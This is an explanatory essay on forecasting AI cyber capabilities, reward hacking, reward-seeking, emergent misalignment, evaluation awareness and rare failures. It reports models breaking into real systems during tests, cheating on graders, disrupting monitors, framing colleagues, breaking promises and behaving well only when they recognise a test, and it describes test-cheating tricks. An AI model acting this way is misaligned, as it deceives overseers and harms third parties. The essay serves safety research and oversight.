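In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software engineering problems, would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos Preview later scored 93%. AI also reached a series of milestones in finding software flaws. An AI system found a flaw in a widely used database in 2024, researchers used AI to find 15 previously unknown flaws in spring 2025, and Google's Big Sleep system had found about 20 by that summer.

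The forecast was good, but the scores don't rule out a jump. The best models failed on about 40% of the problems at the start of 2025 and 20% a year later. Mythos Preview lowered the failure rate to 7% within a few more months. Progress was behind the forecast and then suddenly ahead of it, which is easy to miss because scores near 100% have little room to rise.

Meserole and Epoch can both be largely right because they looked at different skills. Meserole's evidence covers general programming and finding flaws, and Epoch also doubted that there had been a large jump in finding flaws. The clear jump was in developing exploits, which Meserole's two trends don't measure.

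They also had different standards for what counts as a surprise. Someone who looked at the milestones in 2025 could reasonably have expected models to become dangerous hackers within a year or two, and an arrival seven months early would fit that expectation. The same error would disrupt the plans of a security agency that needs to know whether to be ready by April or by November. The evidence is good enough to forecast roughly which year an ability will arrive, but the errors so far are too large to forecast which quarter. Far too few jumps are on record to estimate how often one of a given size occurs, so nobody can make an earthquake-style forecast of them either.

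### Results since June

On 1 December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest test so far, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network had stronger security than AISI's earlier, weakly defended ones and, unlike them, no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

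AISI had spent five months building the test. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The result surprised people who measure these abilities for a living, but nobody can score it as a forecast error because "a lot longer" doesn't specify a date. Nor can the result be used to calculate a new doubling time, since it comes from a simulated network and not from AISI's timed tasks.

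As with other all-or-nothing scores, the jump from a 0% to a 100% success rate may exaggerate how sudden the progress was. On its earlier networks, AISI also tracks how many steps a model completes, which can show that the model is getting close to a full success. Time and cost keep changing even after the success rate reaches 100%. The median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

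The models had some advantages that real attackers would not have. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the limitations AISI reported. OpenAI's safeguards were off, no person or AI was responding to the attack, and a mistake in setting up the network gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But the network was also small and had none of the old, neglected systems that many real companies have, so it is hard to say whether it was easier or harder to attack than a typical target.

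The security firm Irregular found a large but uneven improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. The success rates below are from its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The first four rows are from FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on real software and hardware.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
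| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench (attacks with many stages) | 27% | 59% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

A forecast of the average would have missed that evasion hardly changed. The difficulty labels are also a poor guide to what models can do. Irregular assigned them based on how hard it expected each challenge to be, but GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones.

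These results can also be used to check Anthropic's estimate that rivals would need six to 18 months. On CyScenarioBench, Epoch gives Mythos Preview a score of 29%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 59%. GPT-6 Astra was out by early September, five months after Mythos Preview. So even if the earlier near tie with GPT-5.5 doesn't count, a competitor passed Mythos Preview on this test in less than six months.

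New tests don't stay useful for long. In June, Epoch counted the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitBench among those that could still separate the best models. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on it (Goryachev, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra Scored 100% on an AI Cybersecurity Benchmark*).

Unlike recording earthquakes, testing AI for dangerous capabilities can itself cause harm, and pausing the tests for safety interrupts the record. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people that was not part of their task. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its highest-risk cyber tests and was not ready to resume most of its testing until around the start of October. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra before the pause ended.

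There is too little evidence on other dangerous capabilities to tell whether they are weather-like or earthquake-like. For biological weapons, for example, a fair comparison would need several years of results on the same tasks, and forecasts to check against them. These results are also harder to collect than those for cyber attack, because a computer can verify a break-in but not whether a model's advice would work in a laboratory.

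### From capability to harm

So far, models' capabilities have been only loosely connected to the harm they cause, so a forecast of capability can't simply serve as a forecast of harm. The best available figures come from public catalogues of software flaws, which record each flaw as a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures).

The number of recorded flaws has grown much faster than expected. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for 2026 by 13 November, while another count gives 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI. FIRST, an association of security teams, had forecast 66,000 for the year, and DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September* (2026) reports that the total passed that in September. The forecast implied 37% growth over 2025, but growth had reached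 108% by mid-November.

Exploitation has grown more slowly than the number of known flaws. Garrity (2026), in *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, found that recorded flaws rose 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while newly exploited ones rose 10%. Flaws found with AI were no more likely than others to be exploited. Attackers had used 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%, and VulnCheck puts the share for all flaws at about 1.4%. Because attackers were already leaving the vast majority of known flaws unused, more known flaws need not lead to more attacks.

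The steady 1.4% is less reassuring than it sounds, though. If the share stays the same while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. The two main counts both show an increase, but of very different sizes:

| Count | 2025 | 2026 | Increase in the yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | 884 | 495 in six months | 12% |
| Google | 127 | 141 in eight months | 67% |

The VulnCheck figure for 2025 comes from its annual report on exploits, VulnCheck (2026), and Greig reports the Google figures in *Google* (2026). Google's count includes only flaws both disclosed and exploited in the period, while VulnCheck's also includes older flaws that attackers had just begun to use. Google's count also runs two months later into the year. Google's researchers attribute the rise mainly to attackers making faster use of dangerous flaws, not to an increase in previously unknown ones.

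Evidence of an attack also takes time to appear. For exploited flaws, the median time from publication to evidence of an attack was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025, so many flaws published in May or June would not yet have shown up as exploited when Garrity did the count. Counting only flaws with evidence of an attack within 31 days of publication avoids most of this problem. By that measure, about 200 flaws were exploited in the first half of 2026, much the same as in 2024 (196) and 2025 (194).

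These counts don't measure damage. A flaw that criminals use once against a small shop counts the same as one that shuts down a hospital network, so a few very bad cases could do more damage than all the others combined while barely changing the totals. Harm can also occur without a criminal. Epoch notes that OpenAI reported in late July that two of its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cyber benchmark. They used at least three previously unknown flaws, which would add little to a count of hundreds.

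### What an early arrival means for a threshold

Companies and governments often plan to add safeguards or restrict access when a model's abilities reach a set threshold. OpenAI, for instance, has a cyber capability threshold called "Critical", and AISI's December results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models have reached it. Such a plan fails if a model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready.

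The time available also depends on how quickly others catch up. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are a particular concern because developers can't monitor how they are used or withdraw them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

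A surprise of seven months could use up the whole delay before open-weight models catch up. On Epoch's trend line, a model as good as Mythos Preview was due in about November 2026, so open-weight equivalents would have been due between March and June 2027. Mythos Preview arrived in April 2026, so the same delay would bring them between August and November 2026. A defender who had planned to start work in November, when the first such model was expected, could by then be facing equivalents that anyone can run. AISI cautions that past gaps don't show whether open-weight developers will match the April jump as quickly, so they may take longer.

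A threshold should therefore depend on a test result rather than an expected date. The developer has to test the version it will release, since an earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview was noticeably weaker. It also has to let the model use a realistic number of tokens, since the models AISI tested did better with more. Finally, the test has to be hard enough that the model can fail it. If a model passes every task, as Mythos Preview did on AISI's longest ones, the developer learns that the model has reached the threshold but not how far beyond it the model is.

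## When deceptive behaviour begins

A test of a dangerous capability works only if the model performs as well as it can. Honesty is even harder to test, because a model that is always honest and one that is honest only while being graded will give the same answers. The developer therefore can't tell from a good score which one it has built.

Developers would like to forecast when in training a model will become deceptive. But deception can "begin" in three senses:

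1. Training gives the model a disposition to deceive, meaning that it would do so in some circumstances.
2. The model deceives someone for the first time.
3. A test detects the deception for the first time.

A model can learn a tendency to deceive, first act on it, and first be detected at widely separated points in training. Suppose a model learns by step 10,000 to please its grader, even when that requires dishonesty. If every task until step 25,000 rewards honest answers, the model stays honest until then. If the developer first runs a suitable test at step 40,000, the results will show deception starting then.

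A toy model from the research group Geodesic shows how a disposition can form without affecting behaviour in training. The model chooses between three strategies. One usually fails, one succeeds and behaves well everywhere, and one succeeds in training but misbehaves in new situations. The two successful strategies earn the same reward, so whichever is more common at the start takes over. Runs with different starting mixtures had identical training curves, but only the run that started with more of the well-behaved strategy behaved well in new situations.

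Developers sometimes detect a harmful tendency in their models before it contributes to an incident. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cyber tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these, and the incident that AISI reported in August, to poor operational security and two tendencies in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both tendencies in documents about earlier models, but knowing about them was not enough to predict when or where an incident would happen.

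### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning is the easiest stage at which to study how a disposition forms, because researchers choose the data and can save a checkpoint every few steps. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, to write code with hidden security flaws. Although the training data was only code, the models also gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and said that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of harmless questions.

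Later that year, Edward Turner and colleagues produced the same effect in models with as few as 500 million parameters, using data such as bad medical advice and risky financial advice. In their simplest version, they froze the model's parameters and trained only a small add-on made of a single pair of vectors (lists of numbers). During training, the vectors suddenly changed direction, and this turn corresponded to a sharp change in the model's answers. They called this a phase transition. If every such change came with a turn like this, developers could watch for the turn.

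Julian Arnold and Niels Lörch (2025) studied what changes during the transition. Physicists track a phase transition with an order parameter, a number that differs before and after the transition, such as density when water turns to steam. Arnold and Lörch instead used plain-English descriptions, such as how aligned or how wordy an answer is. They had a language model score the answers and calculated how much of the total change in the answers each description accounted for. They also found that the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the training data is pushing on the parameters, peaked before behaviour changed. If the peak reliably came first, it would be a precursor.

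Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for these signs and could not find them consistently. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. They trained it on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again, and also tried the opposite order. To measure misalignment, they asked it eight harmless questions 50 times each and had another model score the answers for alignment and coherence, each from 0 to 100. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

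They tracked the trained vectors with the same measure as Turner and colleagues. If v(t) is a vector at step t, then

turn(t) = cosine of the angle between v(t − 5) − v(t) and v(t + 5) − v(t)

This measure is −1 when the vector is moving in a straight line and +1 when it doubles back. Rao and colleagues saw it spike around step 200 of the first phase, but the spike did not coincide with the rise in misalignment. In later phases the measure rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The only clear spike in the gradient norm was also around step 200, and they considered it spurious.

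Their evidence against a transition also has weaknesses. The spike comes from a model with the smallest add-on, but they compare it with the misalignment rates of a model with a much larger one. They also tested behaviour only at every 25th checkpoint, so it is hard to tell when a sudden change happened.

Rao and colleagues also found that a difference in answer length explained much of the model's rapid, lasting recovery from misalignment, but not the original misalignment. Training on 40 examples of safe advice had seemed enough to realign the model, and further training on risky advice did not misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

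The cut-off at 30 could also make a gradual change look sharp, as all-or-nothing scoring does for capabilities. Suppose alignment scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and the average falls steadily from 60 to 50, 40, 30 and 20. The share of answers below 30 is then 0.1%, 2%, 16%, 50% and 84%. Rao and colleagues point out that alignment has no smooth, well-calibrated measure that could show whether the change is gradual or sharp.

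Rao and colleagues reproduced the finding that training on narrowly harmful data can cause broad misalignment. The timing of its onset is much less certain. The warning sign failed when other researchers used one of the same training sets, so it is not yet a usable precursor.

### Reward hacking that spreads

In emergent misalignment experiments, researchers deliberately choose harmful training data. A developer is more likely to cause the problem by accident, through reinforcement learning. During this training, a model may learn to reward hack, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to hack the company's own coding tasks later misbehaved on unrelated tests. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, from June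 2026, describes the misalignment in that experiment as strong and consistent, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious users. It found no misalignment this severe in models whose only extra training was reinforcement learning.

Outsiders can't rerun Anthropic's experiment exactly, because the models and coding tasks are private. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom at AISI rebuilt it with the open models Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion). They gave the models hard programming problems with three ways to cheat. A model could make every comparison come out as "equal", exit the program before the tests ran, or change the test result to "passed" in the report.

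In some runs, the prompt described these tricks and included an instruction not to use them. In others, the models were first trained on about 70,000 made-up articles, blog posts and papers that described the tricks. With the prompt, all four models learned to hack under most settings. With the documents alone, only the two Olmo models did, not the two GPT-OSS models.

Misalignment was far less consistent than hacking. Each Olmo model had two runs with documents, which differed only in the random seed:

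| Run | Misaligned answers about its aims and values | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 5.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 7.5% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 1.5% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 1.5% | 15% | 15% |

A forecaster who used the first Olmo 7B run to predict the second would have overestimated the rate of framing a colleague by 26 percentage points and underestimated the rate of disrupting a monitor. Golechha and colleagues also trained control models in the same way, but without any opportunity to cheat. Olmo 32B was clearly more misaligned than its control, but the evidence for Olmo 7B was weaker because its control had also become more misaligned.

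These results are little help in working out when misalignment began. Golechha and colleagues tested one Olmo 7B run throughout its training, but tested the others at a checkpoint just after hacking had peaked. In Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, the documents alone increased misalignment before reinforcement learning started, which Anthropic had not seen in its own model. So part of Olmo 32B's change came before it learned to hack, and GPT-OSS 120B became more misaligned without having learned to hack at all. Hacking also began more than once in several long runs, in which the model learned to hack, its reward collapsed to almost nothing, and it then learned to hack again.

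A stronger penalty on KL divergence seemed to make the hacking harder for a monitor to detect. Models still learned to cheat, but their written reasoning more often described an honest attempt at the problem. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have dated the start of the hacking too late or missed it completely. Golechha and colleagues compared only a few runs, so they do not claim that the penalty caused the difference.

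### Reward-seeking during one training run

A model can hack a grader out of learned habit, without representing what a grader is. Reward-seeking is broader, because the model aims for a high score from whatever grades it, regardless of what its users or developers want. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model gave an even number.

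Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to measure this tendency during training. They worked with OpenAI on a version of its o3 model that had reinforcement learning for capabilities but no safety training. They took four checkpoints, from early to late in that training, and did the following with each:

1. They made two copies of the checkpoint.
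2. They trained one copy on thousands of made-up documents which said that graders prefer one coding style, such as double quotation marks, and that users prefer the opposite.
3. They trained the other copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies ordinary coding tasks that did not mention these preferences, and compared how often each copy used the style.

If the copies follow whichever preference the documents attribute to the grader, the model is reward-seeking. The documents need to attribute the opposing preference to someone else because a helpful model might otherwise assume that users want whatever the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues repeated the procedure with three features of coding style and every pairing of four authorities: graders, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. This took 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint.

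Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the preference for the grader over each of the other three authorities rose from the early checkpoints to the late ones. Preferences among those three changed much less. On two of the four main sets of tasks, the preference for the grader rose greatly and almost steadily. On the other two it rose less, and for some pairings the change was uncertain or slightly negative.

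In a second experiment, the documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish the task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
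| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

At the early checkpoint, the belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of breaking the promise (the chance of breaking it divided by the chance of keeping it). At the late checkpoint, it multiplied those odds by 68. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

A developer who tested only the late checkpoint, while it believed that graders reward honesty, would have seen it keep its promise 91% of the time. The early checkpoint kept its promise 76% of the time under the same belief, so the late one looks more honest by this measure. Reading the models' reasoning might have revealed some of the change. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which reasoning about graders became more common over this training run, and the late checkpoint's reasoning was often explicit about its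 choice to keep or break the promise. But on other tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two checkpoints from the run mentioned graders about equally often, in 30% to 32% of transcripts.

The method has passed some checks. Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please a known authority, and in most tests the method identified the right one. The exception was a model trained to please users, which seemed to favour graders slightly on three of four sets of tasks. The method was also tested on a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to hack its rewards. The average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points for that model, compared with 33 for the original.

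It is harder to say whether reward-seeking is weather-like. Four checkpoints are enough to show a rise, but not to tell a steady increase from a jump between two of them. They also come from a single run, and nobody published a forecast for the later checkpoints before they were measured. In December 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 models from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. The models and their training were different, so this doesn't refute the o3 result, but it means a forecaster can't assume the o3 trend will hold for the next model.

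### A toy model of how reward-seeking spreads

To forecast reward-seeking in a new model, researchers would need a theory of why it spreads in some training runs and not in others. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the basic argument, which is that training strengthens whatever patterns of thought lead to reward, and that patterns which are common at the start have an advantage. *Physics of RL* turns this into equations. On each task, the model either reasons about reward or relies on habits that suit that type of task. Then

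average reward = p × s + (1 − p) × h

Here p is the share of attempts in which the model reasons about reward, s is its average reward on those attempts, and h is its average reward on the others. Training can raise all three. With only one type of task, reward-seeking can win either because it earns more reward than the habits from the start or because the model gets better at it quickly enough to overtake them.

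Training on more varied tasks can favour reward-seeking, because working out what a grader wants is useful on many types of task, while a habit may help with only one. If a model trains on 100 types of task, its practice at reward-seeking adds up across all of them, but the model has to learn each habit separately.

*Physics of RL* calculates how many types of task it takes for reward-seeking to win. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more types it takes, and the boundary is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. A simplified version shows why. Suppose that reward-seeking has a head start in skill, that it transfers perfectly between tasks and that habits don't transfer at all. While p is small, its growth is proportional to p². One factor of p appears because training can reinforce only what the model actually tries, and the other because each reinforcement raises the probability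 of a rare behaviour by an amount proportional to that probability. With N types of task,

dp/dt = kNp²

where k depends on the head start and the speed of learning. If p starts at p₀, the solution is

1/p = 1/p₀ − kNt

Reward-seeking takes over when the right-hand side gets close to zero, at about t = 1/(kNp₀). But the head start lasts only until the habits catch up, at some time T. Reward-seeking wins if it takes over before then, which requires at least

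N = 1/(kTp₀)

types of task. Taking logarithms of both sides gives a straight line with a slope of −1. If kT is 10, for example, a model that starts out reasoning about reward in one attempt in 1,000 needs 100 types of task, and a model that starts at one in 10,000 needs 1,000.

In this simplified version, the takeover would look sudden. The share of attempts that involve reward-seeking, p, would start at one in 1,000, reach only 0.2% halfway to the takeover and 1% nine-tenths of the way there, then rise quickly. A developer could still forecast the takeover because 1/p falls in a straight line. If it falls from 1,000 to 900 in the first 100 steps, the takeover is due around step 1,000. But reliably telling one in 1,000 from one in 900 takes about 700,000 attempts at each of the two points, and the developer also needs a way to recognize reward-seeking even when the model doesn't write it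 down.

The full model in *Physics of RL* also makes the strong assumptions that every attempt is either reward-seeking or not, and that getting better at a task through habit doesn't help the AI when it reasons about reward. Simulations with varied tasks gave a similar boundary, but only on the assumption that reward-seeking is more effective on average and transfers at least as well as the habits. *Physics of RL* says the details should not be taken too seriously, and calls it "hopelessly difficult" to test the model on existing training runs. It instead proposes experiments on small language models, in which researchers could set or measure each quantity.

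Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a more general framework. It breaks down changes in how common a trait is into the contributions of separate training pressures, so that researchers can measure which pressure matters most. Like the toy model, it predicts that more varied training with the same compute favours strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking. Van der Weij and colleagues tested the framework on several training pipelines and models, whereas the toy model has not been tested.

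Neither work appears to have predicted the start of reward-seeking in a real training run. The framework may eventually come closer, because a developer who can measure the pressures partway through a run could try to project the trait's growth. But predicting the step at which a trait will become common is harder than explaining afterwards why it spread. A fair test would be to write down a forecast at an early checkpoint and score it at a later one, as Marin has done for training loss.

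### How much depends on chance

Even a correct theory might predict only probabilities, because chance events early in training can have lasting effects. In one of Geodesic's simulations, two strategies earned the same reward and started out equally common. Whichever strategy the model happened to try more often in the first few steps became more likely to be tried again, and in many runs it took over. With larger batches and smaller updates, the outcomes varied less between runs.

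In another simulation, a model could work honestly, which solved 80% of the tasks, or use a hack that always got full marks. When hacking was rare enough at the start, the model first learned to work honestly. With enough further training, it switched to hacking, because nothing else could earn the remaining reward. Small batches made the outcome less certain, since a model that happened to try the hack early could learn it straight away. In this toy model, a long honest record is weak evidence about what more training will do. Geodesic stresses that these simulations don't prove language models behave the same way.

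An informal experiment with a real language model did produce very varied results. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model 60 times, letting it choose its own reward after each answer. The runs used the same prompts in the same order, with one of two wordings for the question about the reward. Some of the resulting models claimed to have feelings, one sounded like a loyal party member, and another declared its answers perfect. This set-up probably exaggerates the role of chance, because no outside grader rewarded the same behaviour in every run. The AISI runs, which did have an outside grader, still differed by 26 percentage points on one test.

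If production models vary this much, developers could at best estimate how often a training recipe leads to deceptive behaviour. The start of that behaviour would then be earthquake-like in the same limited way as abilities that appear only with some random seeds.

### Models that recognize tests

All these measurements become less reliable if the model detects that it is being tested. Researchers call this detection evaluation awareness, and they can look for it by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. They can also train a probe, a simple formula that predicts from the model's internal numbers whether it is processing a test or an ordinary request. Or they can tell the model that it is in a test and see whether its behaviour changes.

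Probes can detect awareness that does not appear in the model's text. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that an internal monitor detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, even when neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), Maheep Chaudhary and colleagues used probes on 15 models from four families, with 270 million to 70 billion parameters. They found that evaluation awareness grows with model size along a power law, and proposed using the curve to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models. If they are right, evaluation awareness itself follows a weather-like trend.

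The curve is weaker evidence than it sounds. A probe that sorts prompts into two kinds will be right between 50% and 100% of the time. Its accuracy can therefore vary by only a factor of two, so many other curves would fit about as well. The power law must also level off before it reaches 100%. Most importantly, a probe shows that information about the test is present inside the model, not that the model uses it. A larger model may simply represent most differences between texts more clearly.

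Models that recognise a test don't always behave well either. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that often correctly identified an alignment test, reasoned about it at length and then chose the misaligned action anyway. Golechha and colleagues found some evidence that awareness of a test can improve behaviour. They added various sentences to the prompts of an Olmo 32B model that had learned to hack, and telling it that it was being evaluated reduced misalignment more than telling it to act ethically did. The same kind of sentence slightly increased misalignment in a control model that had not learned to hack. The effects were small and came from only two models, so they are not confident in them.

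If models behave better when they recognize a test, measured deception can fall while real deception rises. Suppose one model deceives users in 10% of real cases and its successor in 20%, and each behaves well whenever it recognizes a test. If the first model recognizes 20% of tests and the successor 90%, their measured rates of deception are 8% and 2%.

An AI developer's correction for a steady error in its forecasts may stop working with the next model if that model is better at recognizing tests. Weather services can correct such errors because storms don't react to being measured.

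The comparison with earthquakes has a similar problem. Seismologists miss many small earthquakes, but they know roughly which sizes are missing from their records and can leave those out when they fit the Gutenberg-Richter line. With AI deception, the most serious misbehaviour may be the least likely to appear in test results, because an invented scenario with catastrophic stakes is probably easier to recognize as a test than a routine task is. Extrapolating from minor cases would then be risky, since nobody could check the line against reliable data on serious ones.

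Højmark and colleagues designed their method partly to avoid this problem. They trained false beliefs into the models because a capable model may recognize a preference stated in the prompt as a test. Some of their transcripts show models recognizing the test. In one, the model concluded that it should follow the users' preference over the grader's because graders would reward that.

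## Rare failures at the scale of deployment

A model that passes 1,000 tests without a failure could still fail about 3 times in every 1,000 uses. At that rate, it would have a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, since 0.997^1000 is about 0.05, and it would fail about 3,000 times in a million uses. After n clean tests, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, so a developer who wants to rule out rates above one in a million needs about three million clean tests.

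Measuring a small rate takes even more tests. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculated that estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of 10% takes ten million samples. People send language models billions of queries a day, according to Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. At a billion queries a day, a one-in-ten-million failure would happen about 100 times a day.

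### Extrapolating from near misses

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that nearly always gets a refusal may occasionally get a dangerous answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this fact to forecast failures from tests in which none occur. For each query, they measure the probability p that the model produces the unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour is a particular sentence, they can calculate p from the probabilities the model assigns to each token, without waiting for the sentence to appear. Some queries have a higher p than others even when every answer in the test is safe.

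To extend the pattern to more queries, they use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many observations. Engineers use it to estimate the worst flood in 1,000 years from a few decades of river records. For a wide range of distributions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three patterns, depending on whether the tail is heavy like a power law, thinner than that, or cut off at a maximum. Jones and colleagues assume the middle pattern, called the Gumbel distribution, after converting each p into a score:

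score = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p and can take any value. Let S be the share of queries that score above a given level. At high scores, the Gumbel pattern gives a straight line with a negative slope a:

ln S = a × score + b

The worst query in n has a score that about one query in n exceeds. For that query S is 1/n and ln S is −ln n, so

score of the worst query in n = −(ln n + b) / a

Each tenfold increase in n raises this score by the same amount, which means that −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time. Suppose, for example, that the worst query in 100 has a p of one in a million and the worst in 1,000 has a p of one in 10,000. Then −ln p has shrunk by a third, and the forecast is that it will go on shrinking by a third:

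| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | p for the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.7 | 6.5% |

A developer who asked each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

The line has the same form as the Gutenberg-Richter law, with the score in place of magnitude. In this example, queries become ten times rarer with each increase of about 0.4 in the score. The forecast is also like an earthquake forecast because it estimates how risky the worst of 100,000 queries will be, but not which query that is or when someone will send it.

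Jones and colleagues give only an analogy as a reason to expect the Gumbel pattern. Searching more queries for a high p is a little like training a model for longer, and scaling laws describe a straight-line relationship between the logarithm of the loss and the logarithm of the training effort. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the pattern holds.

### How accurate the forecasts were

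In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each were to give a specific harmful answer. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores among 100 to 1,000 queries, then forecast the highest score among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they also extrapolated from a log-normal distribution fitted to −ln p for all the test queries.

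| | Straight line through the top ten | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the worst query's p | a factor of about 50 | a factor of about 240 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The typical error was a factor of 50, so if both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by an average factor of at least 3,000. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so even large ratios often meant small differences in absolute risk.

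The method did better at forecasting how common dangerous queries are. Jones and colleagues took test sets in which no query's p passed a threshold, such as 50%, and forecast what share of all queries would pass it. Its forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 6, compared with about 4,500 for the log-normal fit. The shape of a log-normal curve is set mostly by ordinary queries, and a small error in that shape becomes very large far into the tail.

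The researchers also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different system prompts, the instructions a business uses to set up a model, and asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. Their forecasts of the model's probability of choosing such an action under the worst prompt were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error rose to 14 points when no prompt in the test set had pushed that probability past 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

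The total risk of a harmful answer can also be high when no single query is especially risky. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues found real cases like this.

### When the line is wrong

The forecast assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Attackers break this assumption by changing their queries when they find something that works. Rewording a request can also make a model more likely to comply, even when the rewording isn't meant to trick it. When Angell and colleagues had a model reword harmful requests this way, the chance that the Phi-4 model would comply rose in one case from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

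The line is also fitted to very few points. If the worst of the 1,000 queries in the example above had a p one third as large, the forecast for 100,000 would be 0.32% instead of 1.7%, and with a p three times as large it would be 6.1%. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses spans six.

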